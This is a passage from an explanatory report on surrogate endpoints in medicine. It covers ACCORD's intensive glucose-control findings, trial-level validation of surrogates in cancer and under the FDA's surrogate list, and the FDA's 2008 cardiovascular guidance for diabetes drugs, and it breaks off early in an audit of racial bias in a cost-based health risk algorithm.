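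When the investigators stopped intensive treatment, they moved everyone to the standard target and kept following them. After five years, 7.6 percent of the people originally assigned to intensive treatment had died, compared with 6.4 percent of the others, as NEJM Clinician reports. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2016) reports no clear difference in deaths from any cause by the end of a longer follow-up. The hazard ratio for cardiovascular death had fallen from 1.49 during intensive treatment to 1.20 (1.03 to 1.39) over the whole period. Once both groups receive similar care, additional years with similar death rates pull the overall ratio towards 1, so the fall does not mean that the earlier treatment later became protective.

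### Did low HbA1c cause the deaths?

*Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality* (Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues, 2010) found that in the intensive group, each additional percentage point of average HbA1c during treatment went with a 66 percent higher risk of death (95 percent interval 46 to 89 percent). If the intensive group's extra deaths had happened because doctors pushed glucose too low, the patients with the lowest HbA1c should have been in the most danger. The intensive group appeared to have a higher risk than the standard group only among people whose average HbA1c stayed above 7 percent.

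Rapid lowering does not seem to explain the deaths either. Intensively treated patients whose HbA1c fell moderately or sharply in the first year had about the same risk of death as patients in the standard group. Those whose HbA1c barely fell seemed to have a higher risk.

Within the groups, patients with a lower HbA1c were less likely to die, even though patients assigned to the lower target were more likely to die than those assigned to the higher one. The epoetin trial also found a pattern within its groups that was the opposite of the treatment's effect.

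The proportion of the treatment effect explained by HbA1c is also strange here. In Riddle and colleagues' fullest model, the hazard ratio for death with intensive treatment was 1.25 before adjustment for average HbA1c and 1.82 after it, which gives a proportion of about −170 percent on the logarithmic scale. Adjustment makes the harm look larger because it compares people with the same HbA1c. An HbA1c of 7.5 percent was on target in the standard group, but in the intensive group it meant that a determined effort to lower glucose had failed, perhaps because the patient was sicker or was not taking the drugs.

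So the analysis cannot clear low HbA1c of blame. Here is an invented example with 1,000 people in each group, in which intensive treatment harms only the people whose HbA1c it brings below 7 percent:

| | Deaths among people who would get below 7 percent if treated intensively | Deaths among people who would stay above 7 percent | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12 of 600 | 28 of 400 | 40 of 1,000 |
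| Intensive | 22 of 600 | 28 of 400 | 50 of 1,000 |

Researchers could use HbA1c to tell the two kinds of patient apart in the intensive group, but not in the standard group, where almost everyone would be above 7 percent. They would have to compare each kind of intensive patient with the standard group as a whole, which had a death rate of 4 percent. The death rate would be 7 percent among intensive patients whose HbA1c stayed above 7 percent, and 3.7 percent among those who got below that level. The treatment would therefore appear to harm only patients whose HbA1c stayed high, although it actually harmed only those whose HbA1c fell below 7 percent.

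Riddle and colleagues adjusted for many differences between patients, including age and medical history, which would reduce this problem if those differences captured how sick people were. They still advise caution, partly because they planned the analysis after the trial had started and partly because many events during treatment could have affected the results. The pattern of risk in the two groups also suggests that some confounding remained. Risk was lowest at an average HbA1c between 7 and 8 percent in the standard group and near 6 percent in the intensive group. In both groups, people close to their assigned target did best, as one would expect if reaching the target was partly a sign of better health or of taking the drugs reliably.

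Patients in the intensive group had an average HbA1c below 6 percent at only 4.4 percent of their visits. The findings therefore do not show that getting HbA1c below 6 percent saves lives, contrary to the headline on one repost of the paper.

Another possibility is that the harm came from continuing to intensify treatment when it was not working. According to a news report by Kalvaitis, the physician Edward Boyko suggested in an editorial that researchers should investigate this possibility. Patients who responded poorly would have received more drugs, at higher doses, with little improvement in glucose. This would fit the pattern that Riddle and colleagues found, but so would the explanation that these patients were sicker from the start.

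ACCORD looks like a surrogate paradox, but it is one in the strict causal sense only if lowering HbA1c itself improves survival on average. The trial cannot show whether it does, because the intensive strategy changed much else besides HbA1c.

### Severe hypoglycaemia

Hypoglycaemia is a more plausible cause of the harm than a low average HbA1c. Because HbA1c reflects average glucose, a person whose glucose swings between very high and very low can have the same HbA1c as someone whose glucose is steady. Miller and colleagues found that, in both groups, people with a *higher* average HbA1c were more likely to have severe hypoglycaemia. A larger fall in HbA1c during the first four months was associated with a lower risk of severe hypoglycaemia.

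*The association between symptomatic, severe hypoglycaemia and mortality in type 2 diabetes* (Bonds, Miller and colleagues, 2010) examined whether severe hypoglycaemia explained the extra deaths in the intensive group. In that group, 2.8 percent of people died per year after a severe episode, compared with 1.2 percent per year of people without one. The difference was larger in the standard group, at 3.7 percent compared with 1.0 percent. Severe episodes were three times as common with intensive treatment, but that alone does not show that they caused the extra deaths.

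But among people who never had a severe hypoglycaemic episode, deaths were also more common in the intensive group (4.7 percent, compared with 3.6 percent in the standard group). The hazard ratio was 1.21 (0.99 to 1.48), almost the same as in the whole trial. Hypoglycaemia tends to affect frailer people, and more of the intensive group had a severe episode and so were excluded from this comparison. If anything, that should have made the remaining intensive patients look healthier.

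Among people who needed medical help for an episode of hypoglycaemia, those in the intensive group were less likely to die than those in the standard group (hazard ratio 0.55, 0.31 to 0.99). This makes sense if hypoglycaemia is partly a marker of poor health. A person who becomes severely hypoglycaemic while aiming for 7.5 percent may be frailer than one aiming for 6 percent.

Clinicians who did not know which group the patients belonged to reviewed 451 deaths and classified only one as definitely due to hypoglycaemia. That count may be too low, because the reviewers had records of prescriptions, earlier episodes and how often patients tested themselves, but these would rarely show a patient's glucose at the time of death. Ferhatbegović and colleagues describe experiments in which low glucose disturbed the heart's electrical recovery between beats, which can lead to a fatal arrhythmia. In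 people with type 2 diabetes, it also made the blood more prone to clot for up to seven days. Repeated episodes can also dull the warning symptoms, so patients may not notice or report later episodes.

In a large trial in type 1 diabetes, severe hypoglycaemia was two to three times as common with intensive treatment, yet there were fewer cardiovascular events. This is evidence against hypoglycaemia causing such events. Ferhatbegović and colleagues conclude that hypoglycaemia is mainly a marker of vulnerability. The ACCORD data support this conclusion for the severe episodes that patients reported, but provide little evidence about episodes that nobody noticed.

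### Drugs, weight and the stress of treatment

Rosiglitazone, the drug in this report's opening example, was suspected early on of contributing to the extra deaths. In ACCORD, 91 percent of the intensive group took it at some point, compared with 58 percent of the standard group. Hoogwerf writes that the investigators found no sign that it played a role. But only about 450 people in the intensive group never took it. If 5 percent of them died, as in the group as a whole, that would be about 23 deaths, too few to rule out a modest harm from the drug.

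Combinations of drugs are even harder to assess. Wilson reports in *ACCORD* that almost half of the intensive group were taking three or more oral drugs, with or without insulin. Doctors add drugs when a patient's glucose stays high, so a high death rate among people on many drugs could come from the drugs or from the illness that made them necessary. In their analyses, the investigators did not identify any single drug or combination as the cause.

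Hoogwerf also considers two other explanations, weight gain and the stress of a demanding routine. The early analyses did not support weight gain. Doctors often told patients in the intensive group that their HbA1c was too high even when it was well below the level that guidelines recommended. Nobody measured stress in the trial, so the stress explanation remains speculation.

More elaborate statistics have not resolved the dispute. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* adjusts for patients whose treatment changed during the trial and reaches the opposite conclusion from the original comparison. That conclusion depends on a model of how and why treatment changed, whereas the original count of 257 deaths against 203 requires no such model because it compares all patients in their randomly assigned groups.

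### UKPDS, ADVANCE and VADT

Other trials had different results from ACCORD. ADVANCE, an international trial, and the Veterans Affairs Diabetes Trial (VADT) tested intensive treatment in people who had had diabetes for years. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares them with ACCORD and UKPDS. The table combines figures from that paper, from Hoogwerf and, for hypoglycaemia in ADVANCE, from *Hypoglycaemia, Abnormal Lipids, and Cardiovascular Disease among Chinese with Type 2 Diabetes*.

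| | UKPDS | ACCORD | ADVANCE | VADT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5,102 recruited | 10,251 | 11,140 | 1,791 |
| Average time since diagnosis | Newly diagnosed | 10 years | 8 years | 11.5 years |
| HbA1c at the start | 7.0% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| HbA1c during treatment, intensive and standard | 7.0% and 7.9% | 6.4% and 7.5% | 6.4% and 7.0% | 6.9% and 8.4% |
| Severe hypoglycaemia, intensive and standard | Varied by drug | 16.2% and 5.1% | 2.7% and 1.5% | 21.1% and 9.9% |
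| Deaths with intensive treatment | No clear difference | 22% higher | 7% lower, not significant | 6.5% higher, not significant |

Intensive treatment brought HbA1c to 6.4 percent in both ACCORD and ADVANCE, but increased deaths only in ACCORD. The confidence interval for deaths in ADVANCE, 0.83 to 1.06, excludes the 22 percent increase seen in ACCORD. An HbA1c of 6.4 percent therefore cannot by itself explain the extra deaths in ACCORD. The ADVANCE patients started almost one percentage point lower, so their HbA1c had to fall less, and they had severe hypoglycaemia much less often.

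VADT complicates this explanation. HbA1c fell further there than in ACCORD and severe hypoglycaemia was more common, yet deaths did not clearly increase. But VADT had fewer than a fifth as many participants, so it could easily have missed an increase like the one in ACCORD.

Neither ADVANCE nor VADT showed a clear reduction in major cardiovascular events during treatment. Their hazard ratios were 0.94 and 0.87, close to the 0.90 in ACCORD. The three trials had fairly similar results for the main outcome and differed mostly in deaths. Chance may therefore have exaggerated the excess deaths in ACCORD, although the investigators were right to stop intensive treatment when they saw them.

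UKPDS gives the best evidence that lowering glucose can help the heart, at least if treatment starts early. After more than ten years, heart attacks were 16 percent less common with intensive treatment, though the difference was just short of statistical significance ($P=0.052$). It became significant after the trial ended, and *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality* cites this as support for strict control from early in the disease.

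The choice of drug also mattered in UKPDS. Among overweight patients, the death rate per 1,000 people per year was 13.5 with metformin, 18.9 with intensive treatment using insulin or sulfonylureas (drugs that make the pancreas release more insulin), and 20.6 with conventional treatment. But among 587 patients whose sulfonylurea was no longer controlling their glucose, the death rate was 30.3 for those who added metformin and 19.1 for those who stayed on the sulfonylurea alone, a difference that could have been due to chance. Hoogwerf takes these results as a hint that how doctors lower glucose may matter as much as how far they lower it.

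Patients' health at the start may matter too. According to *Impact of Intensive Glycemic Treatment on Diabetes Complications*, intensive treatment in ACCORD had a more favourable effect on the main outcome in people without cardiovascular disease or with a starting HbA1c below 8 percent. This fits the UKPDS results, but researchers who divide a trial into many subgroups will find some differences by chance.

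### HbA1c targets for individual patients

Few doctors had been aiming as low as the ACCORD investigators, whose target was below 6 percent. Hoogwerf pointed out in 2008 that no professional organisation had proposed a target that low, and argued that ACCORD gave these organisations no reason to change their targets. He advised doctors to lower glucose as far as they safely could while avoiding hypoglycaemia, major weight gain and complicated regimens.

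The American Diabetes Association's 2025 standards of care take a similar approach. They recommend an HbA1c below 7 percent for many nonpregnant adults, allow a lower goal if the patient can reach it safely, and advise a less strict one when life expectancy is short or the harms of treatment outweigh its benefits. Ferhatbegović and colleagues likewise warn against aggressive treatment in people who are older, have had diabetes for a long time, or have heart or kidney disease.

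Under this approach, two people with an HbA1c of 7.4 percent may need different advice. A 45-year-old who has just been diagnosed and takes only metformin might reach 6.5 percent on a higher dose with little risk of hypoglycaemia, and would have decades to benefit from healthier small blood vessels. A 75-year-old with heart disease who already takes insulin and two other drugs would probably need still more treatment to reach that level, and would have less time to benefit.

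## What comparisons across many trials show about surrogates

CAST and ACCORD became famous partly because their results surprised people, so they are a poor guide to how often surrogates mislead. A drug that lowers blood pressure and prevents strokes attracts much less attention. To find out how well a surrogate usually works, researchers collect the trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and check whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also helped patients most.

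### Plotting one effect against the other

Hughes and colleagues distinguish individual-level surrogates, which correlate with the outcome across patients, from trial-level surrogates, for which a treatment's average effect on the surrogate predicts its average effect on the outcome. Haematocrit was an individual-level surrogate in the epoetin trial, but relying on it would have led to the wrong conclusion about the higher dose.

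Suppose investigators test six drugs against placebo in six trials of equal size. In each trial, they measure how far the drug lowers a blood marker and how many deaths it prevents.

| Trial | Fall in the marker (points) | Deaths prevented per 1,000 patients | Deaths prevented according to the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 8 | 12 | 12 |
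| E | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| F | 12 | 24 | 20 |

Each trial becomes one point on a graph, with the fall in the marker ($x$) along the bottom and the deaths prevented ($y$) up the side. The line that comes closest to the points, measured by squared vertical distance, is

$$\hat{y}=-4+2x.$$

Each additional point of reduction in the marker is associated with two more deaths prevented per 1,000 patients, but a drug that lowers the marker by only 2 points would be expected to prevent none.

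$R^2$ measures how closely the trials follow the line. The squared distances from the line add up to 64, and the squared distances from the average of 10 deaths prevented add up to 344, so

$$R^2=1-\frac{64}{344}=0.81.$$

The marker therefore accounts for 81 percent of the variation in deaths prevented. Some researchers instead report the correlation $r$, the square root of $R^2$, which is 0.90 here.

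Now suppose that a seventh trial measures only the marker. The line gives a best estimate of the deaths prevented, but the new trial may lie above or below the line, as the earlier ones did. A 95 percent prediction interval allows for this:

$$-4+2x\;\pm\;2.78\times 4\,\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{6}+\tfrac{(x-7)^2}{70}}.$$

The 4 is the typical distance of a trial from the line, 7 is the average fall in the marker, and 70 is the sum of squared differences from that average. The multiplier 2.78 is large because there are only six trials.

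If the new drug lowers the marker by 6 points, the best estimate is 8 deaths prevented per 1,000, but the interval runs from 4 extra deaths to 20 prevented. The lower end reaches zero when the marker falls by about 8 points. That fall is the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that lets investigators predict some benefit with 95 percent confidence. A trial could therefore prove that a drug lowers the marker by 5 points without showing whether it saves lives.

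The $R^2$ of 0.81 is also an uncertain estimate. IQWiG, the German institute that assesses treatments for the health system, judges a surrogate by the confidence interval of the correlation. According to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (2026), IQWiG treats a surrogate as highly reliable if the lower end of the interval is at least 0.85 and as invalid if the upper end is 0.70 or less. The interval for these six trials runs from about 0.34 to 0.99, so IQWiG would call the marker uncertain.

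Trials differ in size and estimate the effects on the surrogate and on the clinical outcome with error. Statisticians therefore give larger trials more weight, and the better methods also allow for the error in each estimate. No method can guarantee that a drug with a new mechanism will follow a line fitted to older drugs.

### Progression-free survival and overall survival in cancer

Cancer researchers have done more of these comparisons than anyone else. Their usual clinical outcome is overall survival, the time until a patient dies of any cause. A common surrogate is progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Prasad, Kim and colleagues (2015), in *The strength of association between surrogate end points and survival in oncology*, found 36 articles with 65 trial-level correlations between a surrogate and overall survival. They rated 34 correlations as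 low (0.7 or less), 16 as medium and 15 as high (0.85 or more).

Healio's *Surrogate endpoints may not predict OS in oncology clinical trials* (2015) reports that six of the high correlations came from adjuvant treatment, which patients receive after surgery to prevent the cancer from returning, and six from cancers that had already spread. Prasad and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had independently validated their cut-offs.

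Drugs may prolong life even when the correlation between progression-free and overall survival is low. Doctors often switch patients on the standard treatment to the new drug when their cancer grows, which can hide a survival benefit. A high correlation can also mislead, because a death counts as an event in both measures, which partly links them by definition.

In colorectal cancer, the reliability of a surrogate varies with the setting. *Raising the bar for using surrogate endpoints in drug regulation* (Dawoud, Naci and colleagues, 2021) describes evidence that progression-free survival was a good surrogate in advanced disease in trials of traditional chemotherapy, but a weaker one for modern drugs with other mechanisms. A 2026 review, *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level*, scored 39 evaluations of 12 surrogates for survival in colorectal cancer. Only disease-free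 survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, had consistently high-quality evidence, with a median $R^2$ of 0.92. The review rated progression-free survival and tumour shrinkage as low-quality surrogates in cancer that had spread.

The type of treatment matters in lung cancer too. Salomone, Di Maio and colleagues (2026) compared effects on tumour shrinkage with effects on survival in trials of immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack the cancer. The $R^2$ between the two effects was 0.55 among trials of first treatments and 0.79 among trials that combined immunotherapy with chemotherapy.

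*Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer* (2026) reports a surrogate threshold effect for surgery, radiotherapy and similar treatments aimed at individual tumours in people whose cancer has spread to only a few places. Across 18 randomised trials, the correlation between effects on progression-free and overall survival was 0.80 (95 percent interval 0.64 to 0.91). The threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.79, so a treatment would have to reduce the rate of progression or death by at least 21 percent to predict longer overall survival. The threshold was much stricter, at 0.54, in trials that accepted patients with up to four tumours, but there were only three such trials, too few to reliably predict the result of another.

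Even when effects on a surrogate closely track effects on survival across trials, the benefit to patients may be small. *Breast cancer drugs* analyzed trials that supported FDA approvals and found that effects on progression-free survival explained 78 percent of the variation in effects on overall survival. But the slope was only 0.34 (0.03 to 0.65), so a given improvement in the hazard ratio for progression went with an improvement about a third as large in the hazard ratio for death. The analysis found no clear relationship between months gained in progression-free survival and months gained in overall survival.

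Occasionally a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome it stands in for. In a trial in multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, venetoclax reduced the rate of progression or death by 37 percent but doubled the death rate (hazard ratio 2.03, 1.04 to 3.95).

Organisations that decide whether to pay for drugs don't always see this kind of evidence. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (2025) examined selected cancer appraisals by NICE, the body that makes these decisions for England. The appraisals involved 37 possible surrogates but reported a measure of association for only six. Three of the six came from a single appraisal. Part of its evidence was that patients with no detectable cancer after treatment lived longer than other patients. This individual-level association cannot show that a drug that clears more tumours will save more lives.

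### Evidence for the surrogates on the FDA's list

The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists the surrogates that drug companies have used, or could use, to get drugs approved. The agency accepts some only for accelerated approval, which allows weaker evidence at first, and others for traditional approval, which is supposed to require a surrogate known to predict benefit.

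Joshua Wallach and colleagues looked for that evidence in *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024). For 37 surrogates from the table, covering 32 chronic diseases other than cancer, they searched for published analyses that compared treatment effects on the surrogate with treatment effects on a clinical outcome across trials. They found none for 22 of the 37. *Study*, a news report on the review (Craven, 2024), adds that 17 surrogates, or 77 percent, were used for traditional approval. The percentage is apparently out of those 22.

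For the other 15 surrogates, Wallach and colleagues found 54 analyses covering 109 surrogate-outcome pairs, such as blood pressure and stroke. Researchers reported a correlation or an $R^2$ for 59 of the pairs, and only 10 of these reached the cut-off for a strong association ($r$ of at least 0.85 or $R^2$ of at least 0.72). For the remaining 50, they reported other results, such as slopes, and 26 of these pairs had at least one statistically significant association.

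These numbers measure how much evidence is missing, not how many surrogates are bad. Some entries in the FDA's table, such as dangerously high potassium, are so closely tied to harm that few researchers would leave patients untreated to study them. $R^2$ can also be low for a good surrogate if all the drugs change it by similar amounts, which leaves little variation to explain. Researchers have also analyzed surrogates for some conditions more often than for others. Craven counts 11 analyses for high cholesterol and 10 for high blood pressure but only two for HIV, where the surrogate has one of the best records in medicine.

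FDA officials once described analyses across trials as the usual minimum for traditional approval, according to *Confirming Hope*, a policy proposal from the Federation of American Scientists. More recently they have defended a broader view, saying that they consider a range of sources, including evidence that the surrogate lies on the causal pathway of the disease. That is reasonable where trials are scarce, but many cardiologists once thought the extra heartbeats in CAST lay on such a pathway. Joseph Ross, the review's senior author, told Craven that the FDA should publish a summary of the evidence for each surrogate, or state that none exists.

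The table contains a good model for using a surrogate cautiously. For osteoporosis in men, the FDA accepts bone density as the main measure, but only after the drug has prevented spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (2025) describes another approach, in which a consortium of kidney researchers pooled trials to validate a surrogate, the rate at which the kidneys lose filtering capacity. The National Kidney Foundation and drug companies funded the work.

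### Larger effects in trials that use surrogates

A simpler way to test whether surrogates make treatments look better than they are is to compare trials that use them with trials that don't. Ciani, Buyse and colleagues did this in *Comparison of treatment effect sizes associated with surrogate and final patient relevant outcomes* (2013), using randomised trials published in six leading medical journals in 2005 and 2006. They matched trials by medical field, type of patient, journal and year, which left 84 with a surrogate as the main outcome and 101 with an outcome that patients would notice.

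Among trials with yes-or-no outcomes, the average odds ratio was 0.51 with surrogates and 0.76 with patient outcomes. By this measure, the effect was 47 percent larger with surrogates (95 percent interval 7 to 101 percent). If half of the untreated patients had a bad result, bad results would occur in 34 percent of treated patients for the surrogate ratio and 43 percent for the other. Sixty-two percent of the surrogate trials favoured the treatment, compared with 37 percent of the trials with patient outcomes.

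The surrogate trials were about half as large and more often took place at a single centre, which tends to go with bigger reported effects. When Ciani and colleagues also adjusted for the number of centres, the difference fell to 28 percent and could have been due to chance (the confidence interval ran from 4 percent smaller to 72 percent larger).

A more serious limit is that the two groups of trials tested different treatments. The comparison also cannot show that any particular surrogate gave a wrong answer, because even reliable surrogates tend to respond more strongly than outcomes do. Ciani and colleagues describe complete failures of surrogates as relatively rare.

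Following the same drugs over time would provide better evidence. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* attempts this for drugs the FDA approved based on surrogate endpoints. The original trials reported larger effects than later trials that measured patient outcomes, but there were only three later trials, and they probably did not compare exactly the same treatments.

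### Two surrogates that failed and three that worked

In each case below, the treatment moved the surrogate in the expected direction, so the surrogate alone does not distinguish the best-known failures from the best-known successes.

| Surrogate | Treatment and evidence | Effect on the surrogate | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDL cholesterol | Torcetrapib added to a statin, 15,067 people | 72% higher | 93 deaths, compared with 59 without it; hazard ratio 1.58 (1.14 to 2.19) |
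| Haemoglobin | Darbepoetin in diabetes and kidney disease, 4,038 people | 12.5 g/dL, compared with 10.6 | No clear difference in deaths and cardiovascular events combined; strokes almost doubled (hazard ratio 1.92, 1.38 to 2.68) |
| LDL cholesterol | Statins, 26 trials, about 170,000 people | Per 1 mmol/L lower | 22% fewer major vascular events, 10% fewer deaths |
| Blood pressure | Various drugs, 123 trials, 613,815 people | Per 10 mm Hg lower (systolic) | 20% fewer major cardiovascular events, 13% fewer deaths |
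| HIV in the blood | Indinavir added to two older drugs, 1,156 people | Greater suppression of the virus | AIDS or death in 6%, compared with 11% |

People with more HDL, the so-called good cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks. Torcetrapib raised HDL, but more of the patients who took it died. It also raised blood pressure by about 5 mm Hg, and its side effects may explain the extra deaths, so its failure alone could not show whether raising HDL was useless. In later trials, dalcetrapib raised HDL by about a third and evacetrapib more than doubled it, without the same rise in blood pressure, but neither drug reduced cardiovascular events.

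Haemoglobin is the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen. The darbepoetin trial, TREAT, was the third large warning against raising it to near-normal levels in kidney disease. The first was the epoetin trial in dialysis patients. The second, CHOIR, compared haemoglobin targets of 13.5 and 11.3 g/dL in patients with earlier-stage disease, and those with the higher target had 34 percent more deaths and serious cardiovascular events (3 to 74 percent). The FDA's table still accepts a rise in haemoglobin together with fewer transfusions as the basis for approving anaemia drugs in kidney disease. This is consistent with TREAT, which found that darbepoetin reduced the share of patients who had transfusions from 25 to 15 percent, so a rise in haemoglobin can be a valid surrogate for fewer transfusions even though it is not one for fewer deaths or cardiovascular events.

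LDL cholesterol has a much better record, partly because larger reductions bring larger benefits. The relationship also held for ezetimibe, which reduces the absorption of cholesterol from the gut. In a trial of 18,144 people, it lowered LDL by about 0.4 mmol/L. Based on the statin results, about 9 percent fewer events would be expected for that reduction, and the trial found 6 percent fewer (1 to 11 percent). But a drug that lowers LDL isn't necessarily safe, since torcetrapib lowered it by a quarter and was still harmful.

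The evidence on blood pressure is strong enough that *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for describing planned trials, uses a protocol citing the 123 trials as an example of how to justify a surrogate. But different classes of drug also have their own effects beyond lowering blood pressure. In the ALLHAT trial, patients taking doxazosin had systolic pressures only 2 to 3 mm Hg higher than those taking a diuretic, but twice the rate of heart failure.

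In HIV, the surrogate measures the cause of the disease directly. SMART, a later trial of 5,472 people, compared continuous treatment to suppress the virus with treatment that was stopped and restarted according to the CD4 count. Serious AIDS-related infections or death from any cause were 2.6 times as common in the group with interrupted treatment (1.9 to 3.7). This supports continuous suppression. It also fits a published evaluation, listed by Dawoud and colleagues, that judged the CD4 count a weak surrogate.

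### The FDA's 2008 guidance on diabetes drugs

Diabetes drugs are an unusual test of what happens when a regulator asks for data on outcomes as well as a surrogate. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski combined 42 trials of rosiglitazone and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43 percent higher with the drug (3 to 98 percent). The ACCORD trial stopped its intensive treatment in February 2008. That December the FDA issued guidance asking companies to show that each new drug for type 2 diabetes did not raise cardiovascular risk unacceptably.

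The guidance required the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk ratio to be below 1.8 before approval, which ruled out an 80 percent increase in cardiovascular events. If it was still above 1.3, the company had to run a further trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. If a drug has no effect on risk, investigators need about 120 events for a 90 percent chance of ruling out an 80 percent increase, and about 610 for the same chance of ruling out a 30 percent increase. At an event rate of 2 percent a year, they would have to follow 10,000 people for about three years to observe 610 events.

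HbA1c remained the basis for approval, and the new trials were meant to detect harm. Doctors could adjust other glucose-lowering drugs in both groups, so the differences in HbA1c between the groups were small. The trials were therefore much better suited to testing the drugs' other effects than to testing glucose lowering.

| Trial and drug | People | HbA1c lower by (percentage points) | Hazard ratio for death from any cause |
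|---|---|---|---|
| SAVOR, saxagliptin | 16,492 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |
| TECOS, sitagliptin | 14,671 | 0.3 | 1.01 (0.90 to 1.14) |
| EMPA-REG OUTCOME, empagliflozin | 7,020 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.68 (0.57 to 0.82) |
| LEADER, liraglutide | 9,340 | 0.4 | 0.85 (0.74 to 0.97) |
| DECLARE, dapagliflozin | 17,160 | 0.4 | 0.93 (0.82 to 1.04) |
| SUSTAIN-6, semaglutide | 3,297 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 1.05 (0.74 to 1.50) |
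| ACCORD, intensive strategy | 10,251 | 1.1 | 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46) |

A line through these seven points would slope the wrong way, with more deaths where HbA1c fell further. The slope is mostly due to ACCORD, which tested a strategy rather than a drug. But trials with similar reductions in HbA1c also had very different results.

Empagliflozin and dapagliflozin are SGLT2 inhibitors, which make the kidneys pass more glucose into the urine. If the observational estimate of 14 percent fewer deaths for each one-point reduction in HbA1c applied to empagliflozin, even the drug's largest HbA1c reduction of 0.6 points would mean only about 9 percent fewer deaths. The trial found 32 percent fewer deaths and 35 percent fewer hospital admissions for heart failure (15 to 50 percent). SGLT2 inhibitors also remove salt and water and slightly lower blood pressure, and these effects may relieve a failing heart.

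Liraglutide and semaglutide are GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone that increases insulin release and reduces appetite. Heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, taken together, were 13 percent less common with liraglutide (3 to 22 percent) and 26 percent less common with semaglutide (5 to 42 percent). But complications of diabetic eye disease, which lower glucose is supposed to prevent, were 76 percent more common with semaglutide (11 to 178 percent), possibly because glucose fell quickly in people whose eyes were already damaged.

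Trials in people without diabetes provide stronger evidence that the benefits don't depend mainly on treating high glucose, and that judging these drugs only by HbA1c would miss much of their value. In a heart failure trial, dapagliflozin reduced worsening heart failure and cardiovascular death by 27 percent (12 to 40 percent) among participants without diabetes. Semaglutide reduced cardiovascular events by 20 percent (10 to 28 percent) in 17,604 overweight people with cardiovascular disease but not diabetes.

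HbA1c was no better at revealing harm. Saxagliptin and sitagliptin are both DPP-4 inhibitors, which prolong the action of gut hormones, and they lowered HbA1c by similar amounts. Hospital admissions for heart failure were 27 percent more common with saxagliptin than with placebo (95 percent confidence interval, 7 to 51 percent), but no more common with sitagliptin than with placebo.

The requirement was expensive, and most of the trials found neither clear harm nor a survival benefit. Dawoud and colleagues argue that the requirement produced evidence about patients without damaging research and development. In October 2018 an FDA advisory committee voted 10 to 9 to keep it. The FDA withdrew the guidance in March 2020, noting that the completed trials had not found an increased risk of heart attacks or similar events. It proposed instead that companies collect at least 4,000 patient-years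 of experience with each new drug, including experience in people with heart disease, people with kidney disease and older people.

At an event rate of 2 percent a year, 4,000 patient-years would include about 80 cardiovascular events. Even with an equally large comparison group, the 95 percent confidence interval for a drug with no effect on risk would typically extend to an increase of about 36 percent. SAVOR detected the extra heart failure with saxagliptin because it recorded 517 admissions for heart failure. A programme of the minimum size in the 2020 proposal would probably have missed it.

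## The audit of a risk algorithm that used cost to stand for health need

Researchers can compare surrogates across published trials, but they seldom have similar data on commercial prediction algorithms because companies usually keep the details secret. Outsiders may be able to show that such an algorithm treats two groups differently, but they have to guess why. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) worked with a large academic hospital to obtain the risk scores that one algorithm had given the hospital's patients, the insurance data behind those scores, and records of the patients' later health and costs. They also knew that the algorithm was designed to predict each patient's total medical costs for the year.

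Their paper did not name the algorithm. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), it belonged to Impact Pro, a product of UnitedHealth Group's Optum unit. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) puts the number for this algorithm alone at more than 70 million, and Mullainathan, who co-wrote the audit, puts it at more than 100 million.

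### The care programme and its cut-offs

The algorithm calculated a score for each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs. Its developers deliberately left out race. The hospital used the scores to fill a care management programme for high-risk patients. Such programmes pay for dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments, so places are scarce.

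The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received further information from the records and considered whether the programme would help.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 patients who described themselves as Black and 43,539 who described themselves as White, using data from 2013 to 2015. All had insurance; 71 percent had commercial cover, and the rest had Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The hospital's contracts made it bear some of the financial risk of their care, so it had a reason to look for patients whose care was about to become expensive.

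Cost is also convenient to predict. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost summarises a person's health needs efficiently and is available in many datasets without cleaning. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

### Equal costs and unequal health

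To test calibration by race, Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same score, first on cost and then on several measures of health.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost for the year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost for the year, in the top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

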